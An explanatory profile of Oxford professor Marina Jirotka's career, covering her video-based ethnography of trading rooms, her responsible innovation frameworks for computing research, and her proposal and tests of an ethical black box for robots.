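# Marina Jirotka's research career and positions as director of Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute

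## Career and public roles

Marina Jirotka is Professor of Human Centred Computing at the University of Oxford. Her field uses methods from social science and computer science to design computer systems around what people do and need. She also directs the university's Responsible Technology Institute, a group of social and computer scientists who study how to develop robotics, AI and other digital technology responsibly. She is a governing body fellow of St Cross College.

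Marina Jirotka is publicly known mainly for three views. She holds that computing researchers should think about the consequences of their work from the start of a project. She wants robots to carry recorders like those in aircraft, so that investigators can work out how an accident happened. She also argues that Britain needs clearer regulation of AI.

Jirotka's research and public roles are based on responsible innovation (RI), also called responsible research and innovation (RRI), which means steering research and development towards public benefit by considering consequences early and involving the people affected. In *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues describe researchers in every field as under growing pressure to reflect on why they do their work and what may come of it. Much of her own research funding has come from the Engineering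 and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the seven research councils in UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national public funding body.

### From anthropology to requirements engineering

Jirotka came to computing from the social sciences, having finished a degree in social anthropology and psychology at Goldsmiths College, London, in 1985. She told Whitebloom, in *Professor Marina Jirotka, the accidental computer expert*, that she then spotted a conversion course in computers and AI in a newspaper. She was one of three women on the course and had never touched a computer before. In 1987 she completed a master's at South Bank on knowledge-based systems, programs that store what an expert knows as explicit facts and rules and draw conclusions from them. AI researchers of the period used computational models of the mind to build such systems, according to *Marina Jirotka*,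 a profile in the University of Oxford's Women in AI series. Her later work moved away from the assumption behind these systems that knowledge sits inside one person's head.

Jirotka's first academic job, at the University of Surrey, was on a large government programme to build a computer system for people claiming state benefits. The system had one part for policymakers, one for staff at the Department of Social Security and one for claimants. The claimants' part was the difficult one because most people had no computer at home. Whitebloom credits Jirotka's training in psychology with helping her there and leading her to Oxford.

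Jirotka joined Oxford's computing laboratory in 1991 to work on requirements engineering, the part of software development that establishes what a system has to do before anyone builds it. She preferred to work out what future users needed by watching what they did rather than by asking them because, she argues, people may not know what they want from a system.

Costly failures gave the problem some urgency. Heath, Knoblauch and Luff (2000), in *Technology and social interaction*, cite TAURUS, a system that was supposed to replace paper-based trading at the London Stock Exchange. Its developers had nearly finished before it became clear that the system would not meet its users' needs, and it was cancelled after an estimated £400 million had been spent. They also cite a computer dispatch system that caused chaos in the London Ambulance Service until staff went back to paper. The official inquiry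 found that managers and engineers tended to assume that working habits would adapt to new software on their own.

### The trading-room study

British Telecom (BT), which supported Jirotka's doctorate, was developing voice recognition to help financial traders record information more quickly. She went into the trading rooms to study how traders worked, using video-based ethnography. This method combines long periods of observation with video recordings, which can be replayed to check who spoke, who looked up and what each person did next. In St Cross College's *Professor Marina Jirotka*, she writes that she developed the method with BT for requirements engineering, and that the work also covered service centres and control rooms. The method became the foundation of her Oxford thesis, *An Investigation into Contextual Approaches to Requirements Capture*, completed in 2000.

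In *Unpacking Collaboration*, a paper from a September 1993 conference in Milan, Heath, Jirotka and colleagues (1993) examined share trading in a securities house in the City of London. They studied how dealers carried out particular tasks and combined individual work with joint work. The paper addressed the field of computer-supported cooperative work, which designs software for people who work together. The field had produced impressive technology but few successful applications, and they suspected that designers knew too little about how people cooperate in real workplaces. In a companion paper from the same year, Jirotka, Luff and Heath discussed the paper tickets on which dealers recorded the details of a trade.

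By observing the dealers, Jirotka and her colleagues could identify where voice recognition might succeed or fail. Heath and Luff also studied the control rooms of London Underground, where each member of staff has a separate job and nobody has time to brief the others. Controllers instead speak so that colleagues can overhear. They pronounce certain words on the train radio for the benefit of the room, and they talk through changes aloud when they reschedule trains. If dealers' talk works in a similar way, as the 1993 findings suggest, then a trader who dictates a deal to a machine is also telling the room about it, intentionally or not. Engineers who tested only whether the software recognised the words would miss this.

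Replacing the paper ticket carries its own risk, and the closest parallel is in medicine. British family doctors kept using paper record cards for years after their practices had installed computer systems with many of the same headings. Heath and colleagues explain in the 2000 article that doctors had to make their entries more formal on the computer. Such small changes made it harder to get an overall impression of a patient's illness, or to catch what a colleague had hinted at in the notes. A trading ticket may have similar unofficial uses, which a designer would discover only by watching people use one.

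Jirotka drew a general conclusion from such studies: "Knowledge is also interactional – it's not just residing in the head". People produce it with others, in the world around them. This conflicts with the approach that dominated research on human-computer interaction in the 1980s, which modelled the user as a solitary mind that chooses goals and then selects methods to reach them. Lucy Suchman had criticised that model in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), arguing that people use plans and rules as a resource that does not determine their actions. They have to fit plans to circumstances as these arise, with common-sense skills that the plan leaves out. In a trading room, those circumstances include other people. A dealer's competence includes following what colleagues are doing and timing their own actions to match, and an interview with that dealer alone would probably not reveal it.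 Jirotka's word "also" leaves room for knowledge that individuals carry in their heads, but she argues that a designer who looks only there will get the requirements wrong.

The benefit to working engineers is less certain. The dealing-room study covered only one securities house, and Heath and colleagues conceded in 2000 that researchers still disagreed about how ethnography could inform software development. They also wrote that most such studies aimed to rethink the relation between the social and the technical, and that short-term practical contributions were secondary. The method did spread, and in *Supporting requirements with video-based analysis* (2006), Jirotka and Luff placed the dealing-room study among many others, in air traffic control, healthcare and museums. That is decent evidence that researchers found video useful, but weaker evidence that the systems they went on to design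 worked better.

### Appointments and the EPSRC fellowship

From 2003 Jirotka turned to e-research, in which scientists in different places share computing and data, and especially to its medical uses. She was a requirements engineer on eDiaMoND, a flagship e-research project, where she became interested in collaboration and trust among clinicians. Her later projects examined who owns the data in shared medical databases and how legal and institutional rules affect research infrastructure. This work was closer to responsible innovation than her earlier work on trading rooms because it dealt with how systems affect the people around them.

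| Date | Appointment |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Research fellow, University of Surrey |
| 1991 | Senior researcher in computer science, University of Oxford |
| 2004 | Governing body fellow, St Cross College |
| 2006 | Associate director, Oxford e-Research Centre |
| 2006 | Research associate, Oxford Internet Institute (ended November 2019) |
| 2007 | Visiting fellow at UCLA and at PARC, a research centre in California |
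| 2008 | Reader in requirements engineering, University of Oxford |
| 2009 | Deputy director of the national e-social science directorate of the Economic and Social Research Council |
| 2014 | Professor of Human Centred Computing, University of Oxford |
| 2019 | EPSRC Established Career Fellow (ended February 2024) |

Jirotka's Established Career Fellowship ran from March 2019 to February 2024 under the EPSRC reference EP/S005099/1, according to UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy*. Her departmental profile, the University of Oxford's *Marina Jirotka*, puts the fellowship under 2018 in one list and under 2019 in another, probably because it was awarded in 2018 and the work began in 2019.

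The fellowship funded RoboTIPS, a project with the robot ethicist Alan Winfield of UWE Bristol (the University of the West of England) as co-investigator. Its best-known product is the ethical black box, a data recorder for robots. The University of Oxford's *Marina Jirotka awarded an Established Career Digital Economy Fellowship by EPSRC* describes the main challenge as making responsible innovation part of technology developers' everyday practice. The team also committed to developing new ideas of liability for groups in which people and robots act together, and to producing a first concrete example of a digital technology developed responsibly from the outset.

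Jirotka has also co-directed ORBIT, which trains researchers and companies in responsible innovation. She has worked on a project about responsible AI for autonomous systems and co-led another on a sustainable digital economy.

### Digital Wildfires

Jirotka was principal investigator of Digital Wildfires, a project with funding from the Economic and Social Research Council, in which she and her colleagues analysed how hate speech and misinformation travel on social media. A digital wildfire is harmful content, such as a false rumour or a burst of hate speech, that spreads faster than anyone can check or answer it. The policy work that grew out of the project, titled "Putting Out Digital Wildfires Before They Take Hold", was highly commended in Oxford's 2020 Vice-Chancellor's Innovation Awards. As the title suggests, the work emphasised acting early, because removing a post does little once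 thousands of people have passed it on.

The project team also set up youth panels and competitions on algorithmic bias, online safety and good digital citizenship, and young people responded through discussion or artwork. Jirotka treats the results as research material as well as public engagement. In her account for St Cross College, the entries helped identify how adults might support "digital maturity and resilience" among the young. As an organiser, she calls the exercises highly successful, but this is little evidence of whether participants behaved differently online afterwards.

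As in the trading rooms, the researchers go to the people who use a technology before deciding what those people need. A social media platform is a harder subject than a securities house with one room and a stable staff, because it has millions of users, many of them children, and its owner may profit from the features that do the damage. Jirotka has put much of the blame for careless technology on commercial pressure to release systems before anyone understands their consequences.

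### Advice to Parliament and professional bodies

The House of Lords Select Committee on Communications appointed Jirotka specialist adviser to its inquiry into children and the internet. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Marina Jirotka* and the Responsible Technology Institute both attribute the appointment to her analysis of hate speech and misinformation. The University of Oxford's Women in AI profile instead credits her research on how children interacted with online environments, though the two explanations are compatible.

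That role has ended. According to the university, it changed the direction of her interests, as she began to see how large digital systems could draw in vulnerable users and increase the risks to them. She also met Baroness Beeban Kidron through the role, and the two went on to work together. Kidron campaigns for children's rights online and set up the charity 5Rights. Whitebloom gives a slightly different account, in which they met while Jirotka was giving evidence to a Lords committee.

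Advising a committee and giving evidence to it involve different degrees of influence. A specialist adviser helps members understand a subject and question witnesses, but the members decide the report's recommendations, so the Lords' conclusions on children and the internet, a subject on which Jirotka advised, are not necessarily her views. A witness is less involved than an adviser. Jirotka gave evidence to the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence as part of the Digital Wildfires project, presumably starting from social media more than robots. Members invite witnesses they think are worth hearing, including many who disagree with one another.

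Of the all-party groups, Jirotka is most closely tied to the one on data analytics, where she has sat on the steering committee. All-party groups are informal groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest. They have no official power and less standing than select committees.

Outside Parliament, she joined the working group for IEEE P7000, Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns During System Design, a standard from the international engineering body IEEE. The P means the standard is still a draft. It sets out a procedure for engineers to follow while they are designing a system, when changes are still easy to make, and this subject is close to her own. Working group members draft the text together, so it is unclear from her membership alone which parts, if any, she contributed.

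Jirotka became a Chartered IT Professional of the British Computer Society in 2011 and has sat on the committee of its specialist group on ethics. In 2018 she joined the board of the Society for Computers and Law, which is for people who work where technology and law meet. Oxford's pages variously list her on the society's board, advisory board and steering committee. The UK Computing Research Community, a selective group of leading computing academics, also elected her a member in 2018. She has advised industry as an expert witness for a consortium seeking new revenue from data, whose members included Nissan, Airbus and the mapping agency Ordnance Survey.

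According to the University of Oxford, Jirotka has also sat on the advisory board for EPSRC's digital economy programme and been invited to join its strategic advisory team for information and communication technology. British research councils routinely take advice from the academics they fund, so this is not irregular. But Jirotka was advising EPSRC on its priorities as well as receiving its money, so its support for responsible innovation is not a wholly independent endorsement of her ideas.

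## Her case for building responsibility into computing research

Before computing researchers run a study on people, a university ethics committee checks how they will treat the participants. This kind of review comes from medicine, and its core principle is informed consent, according to ORBIT's *Area 4P Framework*, a guide from the training body that Jirotka has co-directed. A team can satisfy the committee and still build a system that later harms people who were never in the study. Jirotka argues that researchers need a second method for thinking about those people from the start of a project.

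The reason for starting early is the Collingridge dilemma. Nobody can reliably predict how a technology will affect society until many people use it, and by then it is hard to change. Jirotka wants researchers to look for plausible consequences throughout a project and keep the design flexible enough to change in response. She does not claim that better forecasting would solve the dilemma. In a handbook from ORBIT (2020) she goes further, writing that researchers "should actively promote and protect human values" as well as try to prevent harm. The duty to prevent harm is easier to defend, because people disagree about which values a technology should promote.

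### What computing researchers said

Jirotka and her colleagues at Oxford and De Montfort University in Leicester began by asking computing researchers how they saw their own responsibilities, in a three-year project funded by EPSRC. Published counts of the interviews differ. Stahl, Jirotka and colleagues, writing for the British Computer Society, report interviews with 45 researchers in information and communication technology (ICT), plus representatives of industry, civil society and professional organisations. Eden, Jirotka and Stahl, in *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), report 67 interviews: 48 with academics, 11 with people from funding bodies, three with people from companies, three with people from professional organisations and two with people from non-governmental organisations. The figure of 45 probably refers roughly to the academics. On either count, the study is good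 evidence about universities, but three company representatives are too few to show what industry thinks.

Many of the researchers believed that they were already responsible because their experiments were reproducible and they attended to laboratory safety, data protection and informed consent. These all concern how research is conducted, and many researchers struggled to name harms outside these areas. Those who called their work fundamental often thought that whoever applied it was responsible for its consequences. One roboticist, whose team had built a robot that could throw a ball six metres when earlier versions managed one, saw this purely as a matter of performance, with no moral value. A specialist in natural language processing admitted to not thinking about social consequences, reasoning that basic research would have no immediate impact on society.

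Natural language processing later produced today's chatbots, so that last answer supports Jirotka's case well. It also shows how hard her proposal is to carry out, since hardly anyone in 2012, even after long reflection, could have described what chatbots would do to schools or offices.

The researchers also had practical reasons for keeping quiet. Grant applicants had to describe the benefits of their work but not its possible harms, and some feared that mentioning harms would lose them the funding. A cybersecurity professor expected researchers in other countries to continue any work that Britain gave up as unethical. Yet many interviewees had met ethical problems in their own projects, including surveillance, military uses and machines that replace workers. Many resisted questions about harmful effects at first, but towards the end of the interviews some acknowledged that nobody had ever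 asked them about these effects before.

Researchers and funders were less supportive of involving the public, which responsible innovation requires, and they distrusted giving ordinary people a say in funding decisions. One funder barely understood some of the research and so thought it ridiculous to include the public in peer review, but saw a possible role for them in high-level strategy.

Stahl and colleagues found that people in the field wanted more detailed guidance on how to work responsibly. In their 2017 article in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, Jirotka and colleagues add that many welcomed questions to help them reflect on their results. Some also wanted social and ethical research to become part of design.

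### AREA and the four Ps

EPSRC already had a general framework, AREA, which it had adapted from work by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. Jirotka and her colleagues developed a more detailed version for computing, which they called AREA Plus.

AREA stands for anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Anticipating means describing the possible consequences of the research, intended or not. A team might write scenarios, which are stories about different but equally plausible futures, or misuse cases, which describe how someone could use the product to do harm.

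Reflection means examining the reasons for the work, the assumptions behind it and the gaps in the team's knowledge. Daily work tends to leave little time for this, so ORBIT recommends setting fixed times for it, such as advisory board meetings. Another option is stage-gating, which requires a project to pass a review at set points. In the version Eden and colleagues describe, an independent panel then advises the funder on whether the research should change direction.

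Engaging means putting the same questions to people outside the team, including those the technology may affect. The researchers have to listen to these people as well as explain the science to them. The last step, acting, means changing the research in response to what the team has learned. This can be awkward in universities, where grants usually fund multi-year plans.

The extension crosses these four steps with process, product, purpose and people, known as the four Ps. Each is tied to a feature of computing that makes responsibility harder:

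- **Process** goes with speed. A team can write a program, release it and see it go viral on the same day, with little or no oversight.
- **Product** goes with pervasiveness. Computers are now part of so many objects and services that it is hard to say where one system stops and the next begins.
- **Purpose** goes with logical malleability. A computer can do almost anything that reduces to logical operations on inputs and outputs, so one program can serve many ends. Software that finds a relative's face in family photographs can also find a protester's face in a crowd.
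- **People** goes with the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a large system that it is difficult to trace a harm back to any one of them.

These pairings come from ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT*. In the 2017 article, Jirotka and colleagues instead link malleability to product and pervasiveness to purpose. The inconsistency matters little in a list of prompts, but it would be a problem if a funder scored projects under each heading.

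Crossing the steps with the four Ps gives a grid of questions, shortened here from the version by Stahl and colleagues:

| | Process | Product | Purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Is the planned method acceptable? | Will the product be socially desirable and sustainable? | Why do this research? | Have we included the right people? |
| Reflect | How will we review our methods? | What might people use it for, and what don't we know? | Is the research controversial? | Whom does it affect? |
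| Engage | How can a wide group take part? | What do they think of the product? | Is the research agenda acceptable? | Who sets priorities, and for whose benefit? |
| Act | How can the project stay flexible? | What would make the product more desirable? | How do we make sure the future it implies is desirable? | Who matters, and what training is needed? |

### The care robot

Stahl and colleagues open their article with a software engineer helping to build an emotionally aware robot meant to let older people live at home for longer. The engineer is confident about making the robot safe but uneasy about the other issues it raises. Stahl and colleagues leave readers to apply the grid to the robot, which raises rather different problems in each column.

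Under "process", the team has to decide whether it can test the robot in users' homes at all, because the robot is bulky and the users are frail. An ethics committee would raise this too, but it might miss a question about speed. A software update could change how every robot behaves overnight, long after the trial has ended.

Remote control comes up in the product column. Relatives and professional carers can direct some of the robot's actions over a network, which would help after a fall but could also let a daughter overrule her father about when he gets up. If the team consulted older people early, it might give the resident the final say, or an off switch. But roboticists told Eden and colleagues that their field was debating whether patients should be able to turn off assistive healthcare robots.

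The robot's purpose is to relieve a predicted shortage of care, and the engineer wonders about living in a society that hands the care of its elderly to machines. The same robot could supplement a carer's visits or give a council an excuse to cut them, and its code doesn't determine which. Under "people", the team would have to ask who is responsible for an injury when a programmer, a manufacturer, a care company and a relative with a phone have all had some control over the robot.

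The grid puts the engineer's private worries on a meeting agenda, where somebody has to respond to them, though it does not provide answers to any of these questions.

### Five pillars for organisations

An individual engineer can do little if the employer is not interested. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, turn to organisations. They count ten sets of ethical principles for robots and AI by December 2017, seven of them from that year alone, and find little evidence that anyone was putting them into practice. "Principles are not practice", they write. What they want is ethical governance, meaning the processes, cultures and values that an organisation uses to secure high standards of behaviour. They propose five pillars:

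1. Publish an ethical code of conduct, and give staff a way to raise concerns without fear of their managers.
2. Train everyone in ethics and responsible innovation. Appointing an ethics manager is not enough.
3. Practise responsible innovation, with AREA for example, and carry out an ethical risk assessment of every new product.
4. Be open about how all this works, for instance by publishing the membership of any ethics board.
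5. Really value ethical governance, so that it is not a smokescreen for something else, such as returns to shareholders.

An outsider could check the first four pillars, at least in part. Winfield and Jirotka admit that the fifth is hard to demonstrate, which matters because a company could adopt the other four for show. They offer the pillars as a starting point for discussion and do not test whether organisations that follow them behave better.

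### ORBIT and training

ORBIT, the Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT, was the main attempt to put the framework into practice. EPSRC funded its launch phase from January 2017, and Jirotka and Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University led it. In 2020 the project set up a not-for-profit company to continue the work after the grant ended. ORBIT lists Oxford and De Montfort among the company's five members.

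The company now sells seven workshops, which it tailors to each group and teaches in person, according to ORBIT's *RRI Training Courses*. Its customers include universities and centres for doctoral training. Trainers teach AREA and the four Ps using dilemmas from the participants' own research. ORBIT also offers free tools and half-hour introductory courses. The online version described in the University of Bath's *Responsible research and innovation online training course* also covers criticisms of responsible innovation.

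There is little evidence that the training changes research. After a full-day ORBIT workshop in July 2025, APRIL AI Hub's *Responsible Research and Innovation Learning at APRIL* (2025) quoted an attendee who called the workshop an "invaluable foundation". Such comments show that people liked the day, but not that they did anything differently afterwards.

### Responsible innovation in real projects

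Better evidence comes from ReEnTrust, an EPSRC project on why people trust or distrust online platforms. Jirotka worked on it and was co-principal investigator of UnBias, an EPSRC project on algorithmic bias. The ReEnTrust team was designing a "mediation tool" that would let users discuss with platforms how an algorithm had treated them. *Navigating the labyrinth of RI through a practical application* (Zhao, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used AREA. Each month a lead from each partner team logged its activities under the four steps, and the leads then discussed the entries in an hour-long workshop. The team settled on this format after three rounds of trial and error, and analysed recordings of seven workshops.

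Two design changes followed. The technical team had started with a chatbot, but a researcher reported in December 2019 that members of the project's advisory group saw no real mediation in it, since the platform explained its requirements and gave them no options. The team replaced the chatbot with a design that took more input from users. In April 2020 a computer scientist with no earlier experience of responsible innovation raised a legal problem with the team's test scenario, which involved a recruitment website and personal details that such sites cannot legally ask for. The team then revised the scenario.

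The recordings make this claim firmer than most about responsible innovation. But Zhao and colleagues were studying their own project and had no comparison team, and ordinary user testing or a lawyer might have caught both problems. The study appeared in a journal published on behalf of ORBIT. Conditions were also unusually favourable, as two of the five researchers in the workshops had over five years' experience of responsible innovation. Even so, the team had trouble measuring how far the discussions reached colleagues outside the workshops, and one participant wanted firmer checks on whether people had done what they promised. Zhao and colleagues recommend committed leaders, someone with training in each part of a project, a record of what changes as a result, and patience while the team learns.

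*Implementing Responsible Innovation*, published in 2024, describes a less comfortable experience at a large EPSRC research hub. The hub already required every internal funding proposal to include a section on responsible innovation. The researchers, who belonged to the hub, interviewed 14 people between July and September 2021 and worked closely with two 12-month projects that had volunteered.

All the interviewees said that conducting research responsibly was very important to them, and many said it improved their results. Their most common complaint was lack of time. One said that researchers get time for ethics forms because the forms are compulsory, whereas they should think about outcomes but do not have to. Another described the statement in grant proposals, which EPSRC limits to about 200 words, as "funding driven". Several did not know what their funders or universities expected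 of them.

One of the two teams was developing software to detect bullying, self-harm and other dangers in young people's forum posts. It stopped using data from children under 13 because of questions about parental consent. The other team, which studied consumer preferences, found the exercises very time-consuming but worthwhile in hindsight, partly because they helped with its ethics application. The researchers had hoped to write an action plan with each team but ran out of time. They concluded that their work had "little immediate impact" on the projects' research, which seems slightly too harsh given the decision about the under-13s.

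The best-documented changes in the two studies, to the chatbot, the recruitment scenario and the children's data, were all improvements. But the chatbot change concerned usability, and the other two concerned legal compliance and consent, which existing procedures are supposed to cover. Jirotka's central claim is that researchers need a method for asking what their technology will do to society, and neither study includes a clear case of a team changing course after asking that question. Both studies followed short projects, so they could hardly have captured the long-term effects she has in mind.

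Teams without specialists may find it even harder. *Jointly navigating through RRI in practice* (Moreau, Patel and Weerawardhana, 2024) reports that a group with limited exposure to responsible innovation faced a complex process when it tried to apply the approach to autonomous robots for emergencies.

### Objections

Some of the hub's interviewees worried that responsible innovation could become a box-ticking exercise. Jirotka and her colleagues tried to prevent this by writing open questions, and in 2017 they rejected any prescriptive version of responsible innovation. One interviewee found that monthly meetings made the work feel less like filling in a form and forgetting about it. A funder can easily check a 200-word statement, but not whether a team has thought hard. Open questions also make it harder to tell a serious team from a careless one. The hub researchers suggest that research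 programmes should provide time, training and contacts with outside groups, so that each short project does not have to start from nothing. That looks more promising than another questionnaire, especially as they found that such tools need an expert to guide the discussion.

A second complaint is that researchers cannot control what others do with their work. Stahl and colleagues accept that this is often true once industry takes up a technology. They propose spreading responsibility among funders, companies, regulators and professional bodies, so that it does not fall on one engineer. ORBIT adds that most design choices are settled by the time a system reaches the public, so early decisions have lasting effects. This argument is convincing for features that designers fix, such as the robot's off switch or the data it collects. It works less well for published methods and reusable code, which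 anyone can turn to a new purpose. Those uses are hard to foresee because of logical malleability, one of the features that Jirotka and her colleagues stress. They concede in the 2017 article that the framework is "not a panacea" and that conflicts between opposed interests will not disappear overnight.

The objection that responsible innovation binds no company is harder to answer. AREA has some force in British universities because EPSRC pays for the research. A company spending its own money can ignore it, and may have commercial reasons to. The five pillars are meant for companies, but they are also voluntary. Winfield and Jirotka reply that ethical principles lead to standards, and that standards lead to regulation, which gives them "teeth". They add that governments can insist on standards when they award contracts. This route is sensible, but it relies on law and public spending to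 compel companies, so the reply largely concedes the objection.

Relying on public funders has its own risk, because their priorities change. The European Commission made responsible innovation a theme across its whole research programme from 2014 to 2020, then gave it much less emphasis and fewer funding opportunities in the next programme.

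## Her case for flight recorders and accident investigation in robotics

Anticipating harm will not prevent all of it, and when a robot hurts someone, people will want to know why. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems (machines or programs that make some decisions without a person directing each one) should carry the equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical to put a robot among people without one. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield describes the proposal as making the recorder a legal requirement for all robots and some AI programs.

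Jirotka and her colleagues argue that robot accidents are inevitable, that investigators cannot find the causes without a record of what the robot did, and that the public will not trust robots unless someone finds the causes.

The claim about accidents is the easiest to accept. A robot killed a worker at a Ford plant in 1979, and a US government institute counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Factory robots mostly work inside safety cages, among trained staff. Social robots, which for Winfield and Jirotka include care robots, robot toys and driverless cars, have no cage, and their users may be children or frail people. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) therefore expect more accidents per robot in use with social robots. This is a forecast, because hardly anyone counts accidents involving social robots. The researchers knew that a security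 robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because a newspaper reported it.

Winfield overstates the need for a record. He said in 2017 that it would be "more or less impossible" to tell what happened without one, according to Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"*. His own later experiments show that witnesses and damaged parts can reveal a good deal. A log is most useful when the other evidence could point to either a fault in the robot or a mistake by its user.

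Winfield and Jirotka based their argument about trust on aviation, writing in 2018 that people trust airliners partly because investigators examine crashes thoroughly and in public. But airliners also undergo strict certification and have a very good safety record, so it is hard to say how much of the trust comes from investigations, let alone from recorders. An honest investigation might also find that a robot is dangerous, in which case people should trust it less. Preventing future accidents is a stronger reason to use recorders than building trust.

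### Learning without blame

Jirotka and Winfield developed the proposal in RoboTIPS, and Winfield was first author of the project's main papers on the recorder. In their 2020 framework, they took three questions from air accident investigation: what happened, why, and what must change to stop it happening again.

The framework also separates learning from blame. In aviation, nobody may use the information from a major safety investigation to punish a pilot or sue an airline, and similar rules inside companies encourage staff to speak openly. This separation is awkward for the 2017 proposal, which presents the recorder as essential to establishing accountability and responsibility. Separate bodies could pursue the two aims, but both would want the same log, and a manufacturer that expects its log to be used in court has a reason to record as little as possible.

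Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. Rose, who lives in a retirement complex, falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot fails to call for help. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her flat. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. A cleaner tells the investigators that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would not have worked anyway because it also depended on the hub.

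The investigators connect these facts using "why-because analysis", in which they test each suspected cause by asking whether the accident would have happened without it. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to perform one of its main safety functions. Their top recommendation is a backup connection.

Webb, Jirotka and colleagues argue in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that a recorder improves safety only as part of a human investigation, and that nobody should treat a robot's account of itself as neutral. Following Suchman, they treat safety principles as plans that do not determine what happens, so investigators have to find out what the people and the robot actually did.

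### The draft standard

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft standard that any manufacturer can use without paying. It specifies three types of record:

| Record | Number kept | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | The robot's name and maker, the recorder's version, and contact details for a responsible person |
| Data data | One | How many robot records the memory holds, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest |
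| Robot data | As many as fit | Motor commands and positions, sensor readings, battery level, Wi-Fi status, sound clips, camera stills, users' commands, and the robot's replies and decisions |

The draft suggests logging motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera stills every ten seconds, and users' commands whenever they occur. Every record has a date and time, and once the memory is full, the newest robot data overwrite the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

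Every item listed for the robot data record is optional except the time and an error check. This is reasonable because many robots have no camera or microphone, but it means a manufacturer could comply while recording almost nothing useful. Separate standards for cars, healthcare robots and toys, which were expected in the 2020 framework, could make the important items compulsory.

The entry for decisions pairs a code for what the robot decided with an optional reason, such as "obstacle detected". A robot that follows rules written by a programmer can record the reason, but a neural network learns its behaviour from examples and may have no such rule to record. In that case, the log would show what the robot did but not why. Winfield and Jirotka accepted in 2018 that the recorder would help investigators find the reason for a decision but could not guarantee that they would. They suggested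 that designers could avoid neural networks, but that looks much less practical now that so much of robotics depends on them.

A log of the network's inputs would still help. Investigators could run the same inputs through a copy of the network and change them one at a time to see which ones affected the decision. But they would need a fuller record than one picture every ten seconds, because a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 130 metres in that time.

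Security is the draft's weakest part. It defines the recorder as storing data "securely" but has no rules on encryption or on who may read the log. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, which can reveal accidental damage. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, so someone who altered a record could calculate a new code to match. Winfield (2022) acknowledged in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* that the draft was incomplete and covered only the data and their format.

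This matters most in homes, where the recorder could hold pictures of someone lying injured or a private conversation with a visitor. The 2020 framework lists privacy violations among the harms social robots can cause, yet it recommends recording both images and sound. The draft makes both optional, and overwriting limits how long the recordings last, but neither measure controls who can see or hear them before they are overwritten.

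Manufacturers could also keep the data to themselves. After fatal crashes of partly automated cars, American investigators needed the manufacturer's help to get essential data from its proprietary recorder. An open format makes a log easier for outsiders to read, although the draft lets the manufacturer or operator choose what the decision codes mean. The framework would put one of the manufacturer's senior engineers on an investigation team with an independent leader and two independent experts. The team would then have the necessary expertise, but the company could still refuse to hand over the log unless the law required it.

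### The exoskeleton accident

RoboTIPS tested these ideas by staging accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of one, which took place at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. The robot was a powered frame, made by Tribonix, that fits around the wearer's arms and helps lift up to six kilos.

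Volunteers played warehouse staff and a paramedic, and one of the paper's co-authors played the manufacturer's expert. They improvised their lines, and only the man playing the victim, "Paul", knew the whole plot. In the story, Paul is lifting boxes in the exoskeleton when he gets into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps working without a supervisor. A box falls on his face and knocks him out. He later says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face, but his manager suspects he was too upset to control it.

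Two investigators arrived after the performance, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and then read the log. The recorder was designed to capture 12 data points each second, six from the muscle sensors on the upper arms and the signals that activated the elbow motors, and six giving the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of an unplanned fault that day, it captured no data from the muscle sensors.

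The investigators established with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power while Paul was lifting a box, because every value in the log had dropped to zero. The project team had disconnected the power on purpose, at a safe moment. The investigators could not establish what had happened in the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement from the exoskeleton at the time, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike, but they had low confidence in this without the muscle data. The log also had only one reading a second, which is rather slow for detecting a shove.

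They recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and other workers, and a rule that staff must obey a manager's instruction to stop or wait for a supervisor. They also wanted a fail-safe to keep the exoskeleton from freezing under load when it loses power, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous" evidence of the power loss, but they also report that a log full of zeros could mean a recorder fault. They propose a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working. Some data had already gone missing that day, so a recorder fault was a real possibility. The conclusion about the power was still sound because it matched the testimony of Paul and of the paramedic, who had found the arm too stiff to move. The log was useful as evidence against the manager's theory.

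The investigators had trouble interpreting the data and wanted software to plot or replay them, as well as an expert on exoskeletons. They thought reading the log first would have helped them ask the witnesses better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

This staged run showed that the procedure works and exposed practical faults, but one run cannot establish how often a recorder would lead investigators to the right answer. The fault it staged, a total loss of power, is also among the easiest to see in a log. The run did not test the harder case of a robot that works normally but makes a bad decision.

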